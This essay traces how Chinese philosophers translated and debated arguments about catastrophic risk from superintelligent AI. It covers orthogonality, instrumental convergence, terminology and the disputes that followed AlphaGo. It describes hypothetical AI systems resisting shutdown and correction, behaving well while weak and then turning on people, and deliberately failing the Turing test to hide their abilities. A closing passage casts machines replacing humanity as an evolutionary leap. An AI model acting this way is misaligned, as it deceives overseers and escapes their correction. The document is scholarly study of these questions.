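# How Chinese Academic Philosophy Received Arguments about Catastrophic Risk from AI

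## The arguments and the Chinese institutions that received them

Since the mid-2000s, philosophers in China have read, translated and debated arguments, mostly written in English, that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently push it aside. The best-known proponents are Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked for many years at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. Chinese philosophers encountered the arguments first in translated books and papers, and later through dialogues and policy institutes where they worked with engineers. Most of those who took up the arguments had trained in other fields, such as Marxist philosophy of science or Confucian thought, and had their own ideas of what a machine is and what would count as a threat from one.

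### The imported argument

The case is a chain of claims, and a critic can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. Machines may reach human ability and go on to exceed it by far in nearly all important kinds of thinking. A machine of that sort is a superintelligence.
2. Once AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems, progress may feed on itself and produce an intelligence explosion.
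3. How intelligent a system is does not settle what it pursues. This is the orthogonality thesis.
4. Whatever a system pursues, it will usually have reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown. This is instrumental convergence.
5. So people must solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what they intend or value, before such a system exists.

The claim that machines could far exceed people rests partly on physics. In *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, the Chinese version of a chapter published in English as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) noted that neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second and carry signals at no more than 150 metres a second. It seems physically possible to build a device of the same size that runs a million times faster, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Bostrom's 2014 book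 *Superintelligence* added the advantages of software. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarised these by noting that engineers can copy a program, edit it and give it more memory, but can't do any of this to a brain.

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of self-reinforcing machine improvement in a 1965 paper, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits as the source of later talk about a "singularity". Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses every human at intellectual work will also design better machines than any human can. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes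 the repetition that Good left implicit, in which each system builds a successor that is better than itself at building systems.

Why might such a process show nothing for years and then run away? Yudkowsky answered with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a Chicago squash court in 1942. In a reactor, each atom that splits throws out neutrons, which split further atoms. Physicists write k for the factor by which the number of neutrons changes from one generation to the next. On its first self-sustaining run Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, so that 10,000 neutrons in one generation became 10,006 in the next. That looks like no change at all. Over 1,200 generations it comes to this:

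1.0006^1200 ≈ 2.05

0.9994^1200 ≈ 0.49

The quantity doubles with the larger factor and halves with the smaller. A generation in Fermi's reactor lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so 1,200 generations took two minutes. Fermi let the reaction double every two minutes for 28 minutes before stopping it.

Yudkowsky drew two lessons from the reactor. The first was that a smooth increase in input can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. The physicists had added uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer, and k passed 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. The second was that the slowness of AI research is poor evidence that a self-improving AI would also be slow, since the reactor took years of human work to create but then ran at the speed of neutrons. Retellings often omit that Fermi could control the reaction only because a small share of the neutrons, fewer than two in every 240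 or so, came out about ten seconds late. Without these delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

The arithmetic shows that a threshold can matter enormously, but not where AI stands relative to one or that k would stay constant. Fermi could calculate k for each layer, but Yudkowsky had no comparable calculation for AI. If every improvement makes the next one harder to find, k drops below 1 and the process dies out. In Bostrom's formulation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. An explosion requires the system's own contribution to the effort to grow faster than the difficulty. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the matter as a set of open questions about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

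Brundage collected doubts that other readers of Bostrom's book had raised. The economist Robin Hanson thought that innovation is too widely spread for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning who has since become prominent for warning about AI, suggested that growing complexity might block progress by machines and humans alike. All three were objecting to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the rest of Bostrom's argument would still apply if superintelligence arrived more slowly.

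The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that intelligence can in principle serve almost any final goal, including counting grains of sand. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The thesis is not a prediction that machines will be wicked, though it is easy to misread as one. An obvious objection is that a sufficiently wise being would see what is good and act on it. Bostrom drew on David Hume's view that beliefs do not move anyone to act without some desire, but he did not want to rely on it. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them.

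Yudkowsky made a related point, that we can't infer what a superintelligence will do from what it could do without knowing what it would want. He joked that if we could, the future would be full of enormous cheesecakes, because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. He was criticizing people who forecast extermination as well as people who forecast miracle cures, since both ignore this step.

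Instrumental convergence then narrows the range of likely behaviour. Bostrom listed five things that help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. A machine that places no value on its own survival can still have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do more for its goal if it continues to exist. Modest goals offer less protection than one would expect. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then spend unlimited resources checking the count, so long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it valued. Bostrom qualified the thesis by noting that powerful rivals change the calculation, and that knowing a system has reason to seek resources is not enough to predict how it will seek them.

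If both theses hold, a machine's good behaviour is no longer reassuring. A machine whose only goal is to compute the digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because cooperation yields more digits, then turn on them once it no longer does. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. In an old and probably apocryphal story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed all their tests. But it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. Similarly, a machine rewarded for making people smile could look successful while it is weak, and later cover the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Its programmers can correct it while it is weaker than they are, but at that stage they have no sign that anything is wrong. Once the error shows, the machine may be able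 to resist correction, so on this view alignment must be solved in advance.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon accepted that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They also accepted orthogonality, but objected that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. They argued that a machine that outwits humanity must have general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, and humans can question their goals and give them up. Orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, which takes its goals as given. So either the argument equivocates or one of its premises is false.

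Bostrom and Yudkowsky could answer that reflection has to start from the goals one already has. Yudkowsky remarked that he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he does not now want people dead. A machine might examine its goal at length and keep it for the same sort of reason. But Bostrom also conceded that people often let their deepest goals drift and seem content to do so, which partly supports Müller and Cannon. Whether a machine able to outwit people would also be able to question its own goals remains an open question. Even if it could, it would not necessarily settle on goals that are good for humanity.

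### Existential and catastrophic risk

English-language writers distinguish catastrophic risks from existential risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Müller and Cannon treat existential risks as a subset of catastrophic risks. An AI-assisted attack that killed hundreds of millions but left societies able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. If humans permanently lost the ability to overrule machines, that might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

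Extinction alone is a poor definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves observes that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is dying out too early. Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument for existential risk but still expect that badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage. Someone can therefore work hard on catastrophic risk from AI while regarding talk of extinction as confused. Chinese has several competing renderings of "existential risk", and not all of them preserve the distinction between extinction and catastrophe.

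### Where philosophers in China work

China's official catalogue of graduate degrees has long divided philosophy into eight branches: Marxist philosophy, Chinese philosophy, foreign philosophy (in practice mostly Western), logic, ethics, aesthetics, religious studies, and philosophy of science and technology. Universities organise teaching and doctoral training around these branches, so they shape careers. An argument from Oxford about machines that do not yet exist did not clearly belong to any one branch. A specialist in Western philosophy could treat it as a problem about minds, an ethicist as applied ethics, and a Marxist as a claim about technology and labour.

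The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a state research body, separate from the universities, that answers to the central government. Its Institute of Philosophy edits two of the discipline's leading journals, *Philosophical Research* (Zhexue yanjiu) and *Philosophical Trends* (Zhexue dongtai), and employs Zhao Tingyang, one of the best-known philosophers to write on superintelligence. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1981, was officially based at the institute for about two decades, rather than at an engineering body.

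Much of the philosophical writing on AI nevertheless went to journals with "dialectics of nature" (ziran bianzhengfa) in their titles. The phrase comes from an unfinished manuscript in which Friedrich Engels tried to show that the natural sciences bear out Marxist dialectics. In the People's Republic it gave philosophers an approved heading for discussing physics, biology and computing, including foreign work. From the early 1980s universities required master's students in science and engineering to take a course in the subject, which put philosophers on the staff of technical universities, close to engineers. The branch's official name later changed to philosophy of science and technology, but the learned society and its journals kept the old name.

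Chinese scholars took an early philosophical interest in machines. Tian 田 and Wu 吴 (2024), in their history of the Chinese term for AI, *从"控制论"的引介到"中国人工智能"学科建制化的发端*, trace this interest to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which drew them into a philosophical debate when it arrived after 1949. The term *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence", first appeared in August 1974 in a report on a study tour of American computing, and by the early 1980s AI had become an organised discipline with its own training and societies. Tian and Wu's paper also illustrates where Chinese academics study this subject. They teach at a school of Marxism and published it in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, the journal of the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature.

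When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in March 2016, the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature (中国自然辩证法研究会) already had the contacts to bring philosophers and engineers together. Its invitation, *人工智能与哲学的跨学科对话* (2016), announced a workshop at Renmin University in Beijing on 1 April. The co-hosts were the university's philosophy school, a technology news platform and the Chinese Wittgenstein Society. The organisers noted that some people feared for the fate of humanity, some cheered and others were unimpressed, and they asked for a calm look at what AI could and could not do. Their four topics, which did not include extinction, were machine intelligence, human-computer interaction, the present limits of AI, and its social effects and ethical challenges.

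The field's other main journal, the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, belongs to the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and covers the philosophy, history and sociology of science. Its list of most-cited articles includes two papers from the January 2019 issue, *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao 2019) and *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations* (Cheng 2019). In the latter, Cheng Guangyun asks how to distinguish an intelligent machine that is a tool from a robot that is a subject, and answers that the definition of the human must shift from essence to function.

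Marxist premises could also lead an author to reject a basic assumption of the imported argument. In the same journal, Yuan's *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule humans or to serve them?") held that the benefits and dangers of AI both come from its use, which depends in the end on how a society organises production. The literary scholar Liu Fangxi of CASS went further in *自动社会机械大脑* (Liu 刘 2025), arguing that machine intelligence is still human social intelligence in automated form, and that mistaking this social force for something non-human is an idealist error. On such a view, one asks who owns the machine and what they want from it, and hardly asks what the machine itself would pursue. That is reasonable for the AI that firms sell, but it only partly addresses the catastrophic risk argument, which concerns a system that its owners can no longer direct.

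General humanities and social science journals also publish this kind of work. The philosopher Wei Yidong of Shanxi University published *人工智能发展如何抉择* (Wei 魏 2025) in one such journal. The paper proposes an intermediate stage of AI between machines without minds and machines with minds.

Newer institutions focused on ethics and policy. The Berggruen Institute, an American foundation, opened a China centre with Peking University in 2018, and Tsinghua University set up an institute for the international governance of AI in 2020. In 2022 the degree catalogue gained a professional master's in applied ethics. The government was creating demand for such work. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) follows official documents from the national AI plan of 2017 to a Foreign Ministry position paper of 2022, including a 2019 report on ethical risks and a 2021 set of ethical norms. The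 position paper asked governments to pay attention to possible "worst-case scenarios".

As a rough measure of how much scholars write, Di Toro also reports that a search for "AI ethics" (rengong zhineng lunli) in CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic publishing, returned 151 articles indexed between January and June 2025, or about 25 a month. The figure shows that AI ethics is a busy subject in China, but it is a poor guide to how many philosophers work on catastrophic risk. The search can include articles on privacy or on robots in nursing homes, and it can miss articles on superintelligence or loss of control that never use the phrase. The count excludes books, and some of the articles may be by lawyers or educators rather than philosophers. An article that defends Bostrom also counts the same as one that dismisses him in a footnote. Six months is too short a period to show a trend.

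Di Toro's reading of the essays is more informative than the tally about which way ideas travel. Chinese authors on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show very little interest in Confucian, Buddhist or other non-Western thought.

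## Translated books and the Chinese vocabulary of AI risk

The argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk reached Chinese readers through translated books and papers. Commercial presses published the books for a general audience. Individual translators translated the papers, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's institute each hosted the translations on their websites.

One early translation was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which China Machine Press published in 2011. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expected computing power to keep growing exponentially until people merged with their machines around 2045, and he mostly looked forward to it. Li Qingcheng of Nankai University's software school, one of the book's translators, was more cautious. Wu, Wang and Pan (2017) report in *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* that Li doubted Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the rules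 for robots in his science fiction, would reliably bind a real machine. Li thought society would have to constrain the people who build it.

Yudkowsky drew almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that a plan that needs every builder to cooperate fails as soon as one defects, so the essential protection is a machine that does not want to hurt anyone. Li's remedy suits a state that can license laboratories, but it does little if one laboratory evades licensing.

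CITIC Press published a Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, a year after the English edition. Chinese editions of four more books came out between 2018 and 2023: *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark, *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and *The Alignment Problem* by the American writer Brian Christian. Christian's book, which explains the ordinary engineering failures that make alignment hard, came out last. So for about eight years, Chinese readers who relied on books could learn more about superintelligence than about why existing systems don't work as intended.

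### Yudkowsky's chapter in Chinese

The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's chapter gives no translator's name or date of translation, but it was probably made between 2008 and 2013. The translator worked from the draft of 31 August 2006 and kept its placeholder "XXX-YYY" where the printed book would have page numbers. Yet the heading describes the chapter as already published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. The Korean version, which follows the same draft, still lists the chapter as forthcoming. The Chinese heading also gives Yudkowsky's employer as the Singularity Institute, a name that the organisation dropped in 2013. However, someone could have updated the heading of an older translation.

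The translator rendered "existential risk" as *shengcun weiji* (生存危机), "survival crisis". *Shengcun* means staying alive, but Bostrom's concept also covers futures in which humanity survives with its prospects ruined. A *weiji* is a crisis that is already pressing, while a risk can be remote. The chapter's title uses the ordinary word for risk, *fengxian* (风险), for "global risk", so Chinese readers can't tell from the wording that existential risks are one kind of global risk.

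The definition is also mistranslated. Its second half, about lost potential, becomes in Chinese the loss of all potential for *producing* intelligent life, which is close to extinction again. Later on, Yudkowsky sorts bad outcomes by Bostrom's nicknames. If machines exterminate people, that is a "Bang". If they take control of the future and do nothing worthwhile with it, that is a "Shriek", a "Whimper" or a "Crunch". The translator took the last three for proper names and spelled them out by sound, so "Shriek" became Shiruike (史瑞克), the Chinese name of the cartoon ogre Shrek. This obscures the passage about humanity losing its future without a war of extermination.

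The translator did better with the step from ability to motive. Yudkowsky's joke about city-sized cheesecakes becomes the "big cake fallacy" (*da dangao miuwu* 大蛋糕谬误), and the analysis behind it is clear in Chinese. Yudkowsky writes out familiar arguments about AI and inserts the missing premise in brackets. One is that a powerful AI could do every job better than people [and would decide to], so people will either starve or watch television. The translation uses ordinary words for ability (*nengli* 能力) and motive (*dongji* 动机), so readers need no training to understand them.

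Yudkowsky then questions his own distinction, because anyone who treats motive as a separate part that could be added to ability is already picturing the machine as a kind of person. He prefers to speak of an "optimisation process" (*youhua guocheng* 优化过程), a system that steers the world into a small region of possible outcomes. If a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, someone who knows a capable system's target can predict where it will end up without being able to predict its moves.

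Engineers in China later used the same pair of words. In *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for security risks of artificial general intelligence"), Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed assessing advanced systems by their ability, motive and behaviour, and recommended "motivation selection" as a safeguard. Bostrom uses that phrase in *Superintelligence* for methods of shaping a machine's goals, so Liu and colleagues are more likely to have taken the distinction from him than from Yudkowsky.

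Yudkowsky wrote before "alignment" became the usual word, and he called his goal Friendly AI, with a capital F to separate the technical term from ordinary friendliness. The translator kept his explanation of the capital, but Chinese script has no capital letters. *Youhao* (友好) AI therefore looks like AI that is nice to people, the comfortable picture Yudkowsky wanted to get rid of.

More surprisingly, the translator kept in full Yudkowsky's discussion of communism as an example of failure. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, in which a program does not do what its author thinks it does, from philosophical failure, in which the author succeeds in building the wrong thing. He used communism to illustrate the second kind. Its early advocates, he wrote, were clever and honest people who wanted workers to have easier lives, and they had no Soviet example to warn them. He added that power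 corrupted the communists who later won it. A mainland press would probably have cut or softened this passage, but an American institute with a PDF on its website had no need to.

Yudkowsky's political example supports an argument against programming a political system into an AI. Someone who favours communism believes that it will make people happier and richer, which may be false, and judges that this result would be good. A programmer who writes the political system into an AI makes the conclusion permanent and removes the means of checking it. Yudkowsky remarks that if Charles Babbage had lived before Copernicus and built a thinking machine, it would not have gone on believing forever that the Sun circles the Earth. He applies the point to every favourite political system, so a Marxist reader could reject his history and still accept the argument. That reader could even use it against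 engineers who build liberal values into a machine and call them human values.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Zhu Xiaohu, who gave his affiliation as University AI, translated Bostrom's working paper *弱势世界假设* (2018) ("The vulnerable world hypothesis"). In a short foreword in Chinese and English, he recommended the hypothesis as a new way to weigh the risks of technologies against their benefits.

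Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks the reader to imagine that anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Many cities would soon be destroyed, because there would always be people willing to use one. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology such devastation becomes extremely likely, unless states acquire far greater powers of preventive policing and global governance. AI has only a small part in the argument. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the race to build superintelligence, in which a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose to someone more reckless.

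The paper is useful for vocabulary because Bostrom defines devastation numerically, as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. This threshold is catastrophic but well short of extinction, and Bostrom gives the existential version of the hypothesis a separate label.

The contrast is hard to follow in Chinese. Zhu writes *cunzai fengxian* (存在风险, "existence risk") and *cunzaixing zainan* (存在性灾难, "existence-type catastrophe"), but elsewhere *cunzai zhuyi de zainan* (存在主义的灾难), which means "existentialist catastrophe". His definition of existential catastrophe breaks off after the words for "permanent withering", leaving the part about humanity's potential as a sentence fragment. Both translators therefore got the same half of Bostrom's definition wrong. Zhu also misstates Bostrom's view of the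 hypothesis. Bostrom considers the question open and thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but in the Chinese he seems to think that it is false.

A reader could correct all these problems by comparing the translations with the English, but neither of these free texts alone gives a usable account of an existential catastrophe that does not cause extinction.

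### Rival terms

Scholars writing in Chinese added their own translations. Yao and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence"), chose *shengcunxing fengxian* (生存性风险), which restores the word for risk. They use the term to cover both possible extinction and the problems AI has already caused with algorithms and employment. The Chinese word makes this easier than the English would, because *shengcun* can also mean subsistence. Chinese official documents in English, for example, translate *shengcunquan* (生存权) as the "right to subsistence". Losing a livelihood can therefore sound like a small *shengcun* risk, whereas in Bostrom's sense job losses on any scale are not an existential catastrophe unless humanity's whole future is also lost.

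The word "superintelligence" has caused less trouble. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, uses *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the term in the Chinese title of Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky's translator had used several words, including *chaoji zhihui* (超级智慧). *Zhihui* can mean intelligence, but it is also the normal word for wisdom. The orthogonality thesis depends on distinguishing skill at achieving goals from good judgment about which goals to have, so a term that suggests "super-wisdom" is unfortunate. Wu and colleagues report that Hong Xiaowen, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, similarly thought people should distinguish intelligence, intellect and wisdom, and that machines had got no further than intelligence.

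The current word for alignment, *duiqi* (对齐), is also used for aligning text to a margin. It does not specify what a machine should be aligned with, and Yang and Zhou (2024), in *超级智能* ("Superintelligence"), complained of two common misunderstandings of it. Orthogonality has a literal equivalent in *zhengjiaoxing* (正交性), from the mathematical term for perpendicular lines. Yudkowsky's chapter predates the English term and explains the idea only in terms of ability and motive.

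| English term | Chinese wording | Literal sense | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *shengcun weiji* 生存危机 | survival crisis | Yudkowsky |
| Existential risk | *shengcunxing fengxian* 生存性风险 | survival-type risk | Yao and Zhang |
| Existential risk | *cunzai fengxian* 存在风险 | existence risk | Zhu's Bostrom |
| Superintelligence | *chaoji zhihui* 超级智慧 | super-intelligence or super-wisdom | Yudkowsky |
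| Superintelligence | *chaoji zhineng* 超级智能 | super-intelligence | Yang and Zhou |
| Superintelligence | *chaoji rengong zhineng* 超级人工智能 | super artificial intelligence | Yao and Zhang |
| Alignment | *youhao* 友好 (for "Friendly" AI) | friendly | Yudkowsky |
| Alignment | *fuyu renlei jiazhiguan* 赋予人类价值观 | giving it human values | Liu and colleagues |
| Alignment | *duiqi* 对齐 | lining up | Yang and Zhou |
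| Orthogonality | *nengli* 能力 and *dongji* 动机 | ability and motive (the idea without the label) | Yudkowsky |
| Orthogonality | *zhengjiaoxing* 正交性 | being at right angles | general mathematical usage |

### From "existential" to "ontological"

By 2025, Yang's English abstracts used "ontological risk" alongside "existential". Ontology is the branch of philosophy that studies what it is for something to be, so it has no obvious connection to human extinction.

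1. The English word "existence" covers both staying alive and simply being. Chinese has *shengcun* for staying alive and *cunzai* (存在) for being, so a translator of "existential" has to choose.
2. *Cunzai* is also the philosophers' technical word for being. Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*, a founding text of existential philosophy, is *Cunzai yu shijian* in Chinese.
3. With the character *lun* (论), "theory", *cunzai* becomes *cunzailun* (存在论), a standard word for ontology. "Existence risk" (*cunzai fengxian*) and "ontological risk" (*cunzailun fengxian*) therefore differ by one character.
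4. That character changes the question. Existence risk concerns whether humans will go on existing. Ontological risk concerns what sort of existence they will have.

Chinese has another word for ontology, built on *benti* (本体), which readers would not mistake for a reference to extinction, as they might *cunzailun*. For example, *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* ("Rethinking the singularity theory of AI based on ChatGPT") criticizes the idea that machines will overtake people, and its *benti* heading covers the assumptions that the world is number and that a human being is a machine.

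Translation also goes from Chinese into English. *AI 焦虑* ("AI anxiety"; Shen 沈 and Hu 胡 2025) offers a *cunzailun* reading of the unease around ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, and its English title includes the phrase "An Existential Interpretation". The wording is reasonable because the paper draws on Heidegger's contrast between fear, which has a definite object, and anxiety about one's existence as a whole, for which "existential" is the natural English word. But *cunzailun* can therefore be translated as either "ontological" or "existential".

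Yang's usage is the best test of whether the shift is an error. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) observed that philosophers describe the trouble with superintelligence as an "existential problem", social scientists as "ontological risk" and natural scientists as "catastrophic risk". This is an odd description of English usage, because the philosopher Bostrom made "existential risk" a standard term and many AI scientists have adopted it. Yang also treats the three terms as the vocabularies of different disciplines, rather than treating existential risk as a kind of catastrophic risk. And a "problem" need not be a risk, since it has no probability attached.

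Yang's writing mostly fits a deliberate change of concept, not a simple mistranslation. We would expect an author who had mistranslated the term to write "ontological risk" and then discuss extinction as Bostrom does. An author who was changing the concept would keep both terms, give the new one its own content and draw on different sources. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) argued that superintelligence would be a break in the development of AI and not just a further stage. His Chinese text describes the ontological side of that break using Zhao Tingyang's phrase "upgrade of existence" (*cunzai de shengji* 存在的升级), which means that an invention opens up a new possible way of life. Yang thought "upgrade" too gradual for superintelligence and replaced it with "leap", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. In a 2026 article,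 *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* ("Superintelligence and the resolution of ontological dilemmas"), he suggested that a superintelligence might *solve* ontological problems, which would make no sense if "ontological" were a slip for "threatening extinction".

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan later defined the term in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. They count as ontological risks the changes that superintelligence brings to how people live and exist. In the Chinese text they contrast these with "empirical" risks such as false information and AI deception. They describe humans as "thrown" into intelligent systems, borrowing Heidegger's word for finding oneself in a world one did not choose. Their listed expert advisers include Wang Qingjie, who translated *Being and Time* into Chinese with Chen Jiaying. That translation uses *cunzailun* for "ontological" and *shengcunlun*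 (生存论) for "existential" in Heidegger's sense, and the English version of the Fudan report follows the same pairing. Wang may not have checked every term, but Yang and his colleagues clearly knew that "ontological" and "existential" were different concepts.

These writers did not always use the terms carefully. In his Chinese article, Yang first presents Zhao as moving from a problem of knowledge to one of *cunzailun*, and later as moving from knowledge to *shengcunlun*. The Chinese version of the Fudan paper ties ontological risk to superintelligence in one passage, but in another it ties ontological risk to AI in general and reserves "catastrophic" for superintelligence. The English version applies both adjectives to superintelligence. The evidence therefore points to a deliberate but loose reworking that the Chinese language made easy. Zhu's "existentialist catastrophe", by contrast, looks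 like a mistake, since he attaches no existentialist idea to it.

The change matters most when the two concepts classify the same event differently. The Fudan authors' main case is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot in 2025 and later died by suicide. His father then sued Google. The death is a tragedy but not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity's future does not depend on it. They treat the case as evidence that AI is entering people's emotions and relationships, and so changing the way they exist. The reworked concept covers harms that a list of extinction scenarios would miss, but it no longer indicates how bad an outcome is, since an existential catastrophe is terrible by definition and an "upgrade of existence" could be welcome.

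English readers who take "ontological" to mean "existential" will misjudge what the Fudan authors are claiming. An argument that extinction is improbable does not rebut claims about ontological risk, and proof that chatbots are changing how people live is not evidence that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Yang also worries about extinction and lists the end of human life among the possible results of superintelligence, but his case for ontological risk does not depend on extinction.

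## The dispute over the AI threat after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2021

Chinese readers of Kurzweil and Bostrom already had an argument about dangerous machines when AlphaGo became the first impressive machine they could apply it to. AlphaGo beat the Korean player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and the leading Chinese player, Ke Jie, three games to none in May 2017. That July the science magazine 科技导报 (2017) reported that opinion had polarized over whether AI would threaten humanity. Not everyone who was alarmed had extinction in mind. The magazine started from a newspaper column by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who worried about economic imbalance and shifts in global power, neither of which requires a superintelligence.

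### Jiang Xiaoyuan and the tiger

Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was already worried about AI before AlphaGo. In an article for the 2015 World Robot Conference, published in 科技导报 (2015), he wrote that it might take decades to get from weak AI, which does particular tasks, to strong AI, which matches people in general. He expected the next step, to superintelligence, to be much faster, and had seen forecasts of between two and thirty years for it. He thought people would start to lose control of AI at the strong stage and have none left at the superintelligent stage.

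Jiang therefore accepted the first two steps of the imported argument, superintelligence and a rapid rise to it. He drew some of his support for them from fiction. He and a colleague had just translated a selection of science fiction stories from the journal *Nature*, and most of the ten or so about AI ended badly. He explained that Western science fiction writers have an unwritten rule that they should question research and imagine where it might go wrong. But if writers follow such a rule, their unhappy endings are weak evidence of how likely those outcomes are.

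He had better arguments at a public discussion in Shanghai in July 2017, which the newspaper 文汇报 (2017) printed at length. One was about jobs:

1. When people worry about unemployment, AI experts answer that new technology destroys old jobs but creates new ones.
2. The same experts predict that AI will be able to do more than 90% of jobs.
3. If so, AI will probably be able to do most of the new jobs too.
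4. Unemployment will then be widespread, society will become irreversibly unstable, and AI may finally destroy humanity.

The first three steps expose a tension in what the experts were telling the public. The fourth goes too far, because Jiang did not explain how unrest among people would lead to destruction by machines. Jiang's argument doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis or even on superintelligence, so someone who rejects Bostrom entirely could still accept most of it.

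Jiang also compared AI developers to people who raise a tiger and reassure themselves that it is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to settle whether the tiger is dangerous before deciding whether to raise it. In reply, Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan, admitted that while a risk is small or still controllable, researchers mostly think about whether the technology is feasible. Jiang preferred to stop some technologies at the source, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom wanted to solve alignment before building the machine.

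Jiang did not hold to this remedy for AI, however. Lin Longnian, a brain scientist at East China Normal University, had put the chances at 50% that humans would wipe out the machines and 50% that the machines would wipe out humans. Jiang asked why anyone would develop them in that case. Lin replied that American and British scientists would carry on even if China stopped, and that a country that falls behind gets beaten. Jiang conceded the point, calling AI a controversial technology that China currently has no choice but to develop. He said that China should approach military AI in the spirit of its early nuclear weapons and satellite programme. The most alarmed speaker on the stage therefore supported the race, at least for military uses. He compared the situation to that of Einstein, who urged Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb and later called for a ban on nuclear weapons, which suggests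 that he saw developing AI as a necessary evil.

Jiang's most original remark was about the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its written answers from a person's. He said that a machine with bad intentions might deliberately fail the test to avoid alarming anyone. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worried about machines that behave well while they are weak, and Jiang added that a machine might also hide how capable it is.

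### Strong AI as humanity's offspring

Zhai Zhenming, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University who also ran a laboratory on human-machine interaction, and his doctoral student Peng Xiaoyun took a position between alarm and doubt. Their paper *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong AI' change the world?") repeatedly cites the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book (Zhai and Peng, 2016). They used "strong AI" more narrowly than Jiang, to mean a machine with a mind of its own.

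Zhai and Peng's argument starts from two features of minds, intentionality (the way a thought is about something) and qualia (the felt character of experience, such as what pain is like). A program might pass the Turing test without either. They held that every machine built without drawing on quantum mechanics, including AlphaGo, is a tool that exceeds people only in certain respects. If such a machine goes out of control, it does so the way an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant does. In their view, the real danger is that a few people will use it to damage the freedom and dignity of everyone else.

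A machine with a mind, however, which they thought quantum computing might one day make possible, would be a person and deserve the same rights and respect as humans. Its makers would have created a new subject without designing its individual character, roughly as parents do. They argued that such machines would therefore be humanity's descendants, and that if they replaced us, this would be an evolutionary leap in how humanity reproduces. Humanity would continue even if the machines rebelled and conquered their predecessors, because this would be one more conquest of one group of people by another.

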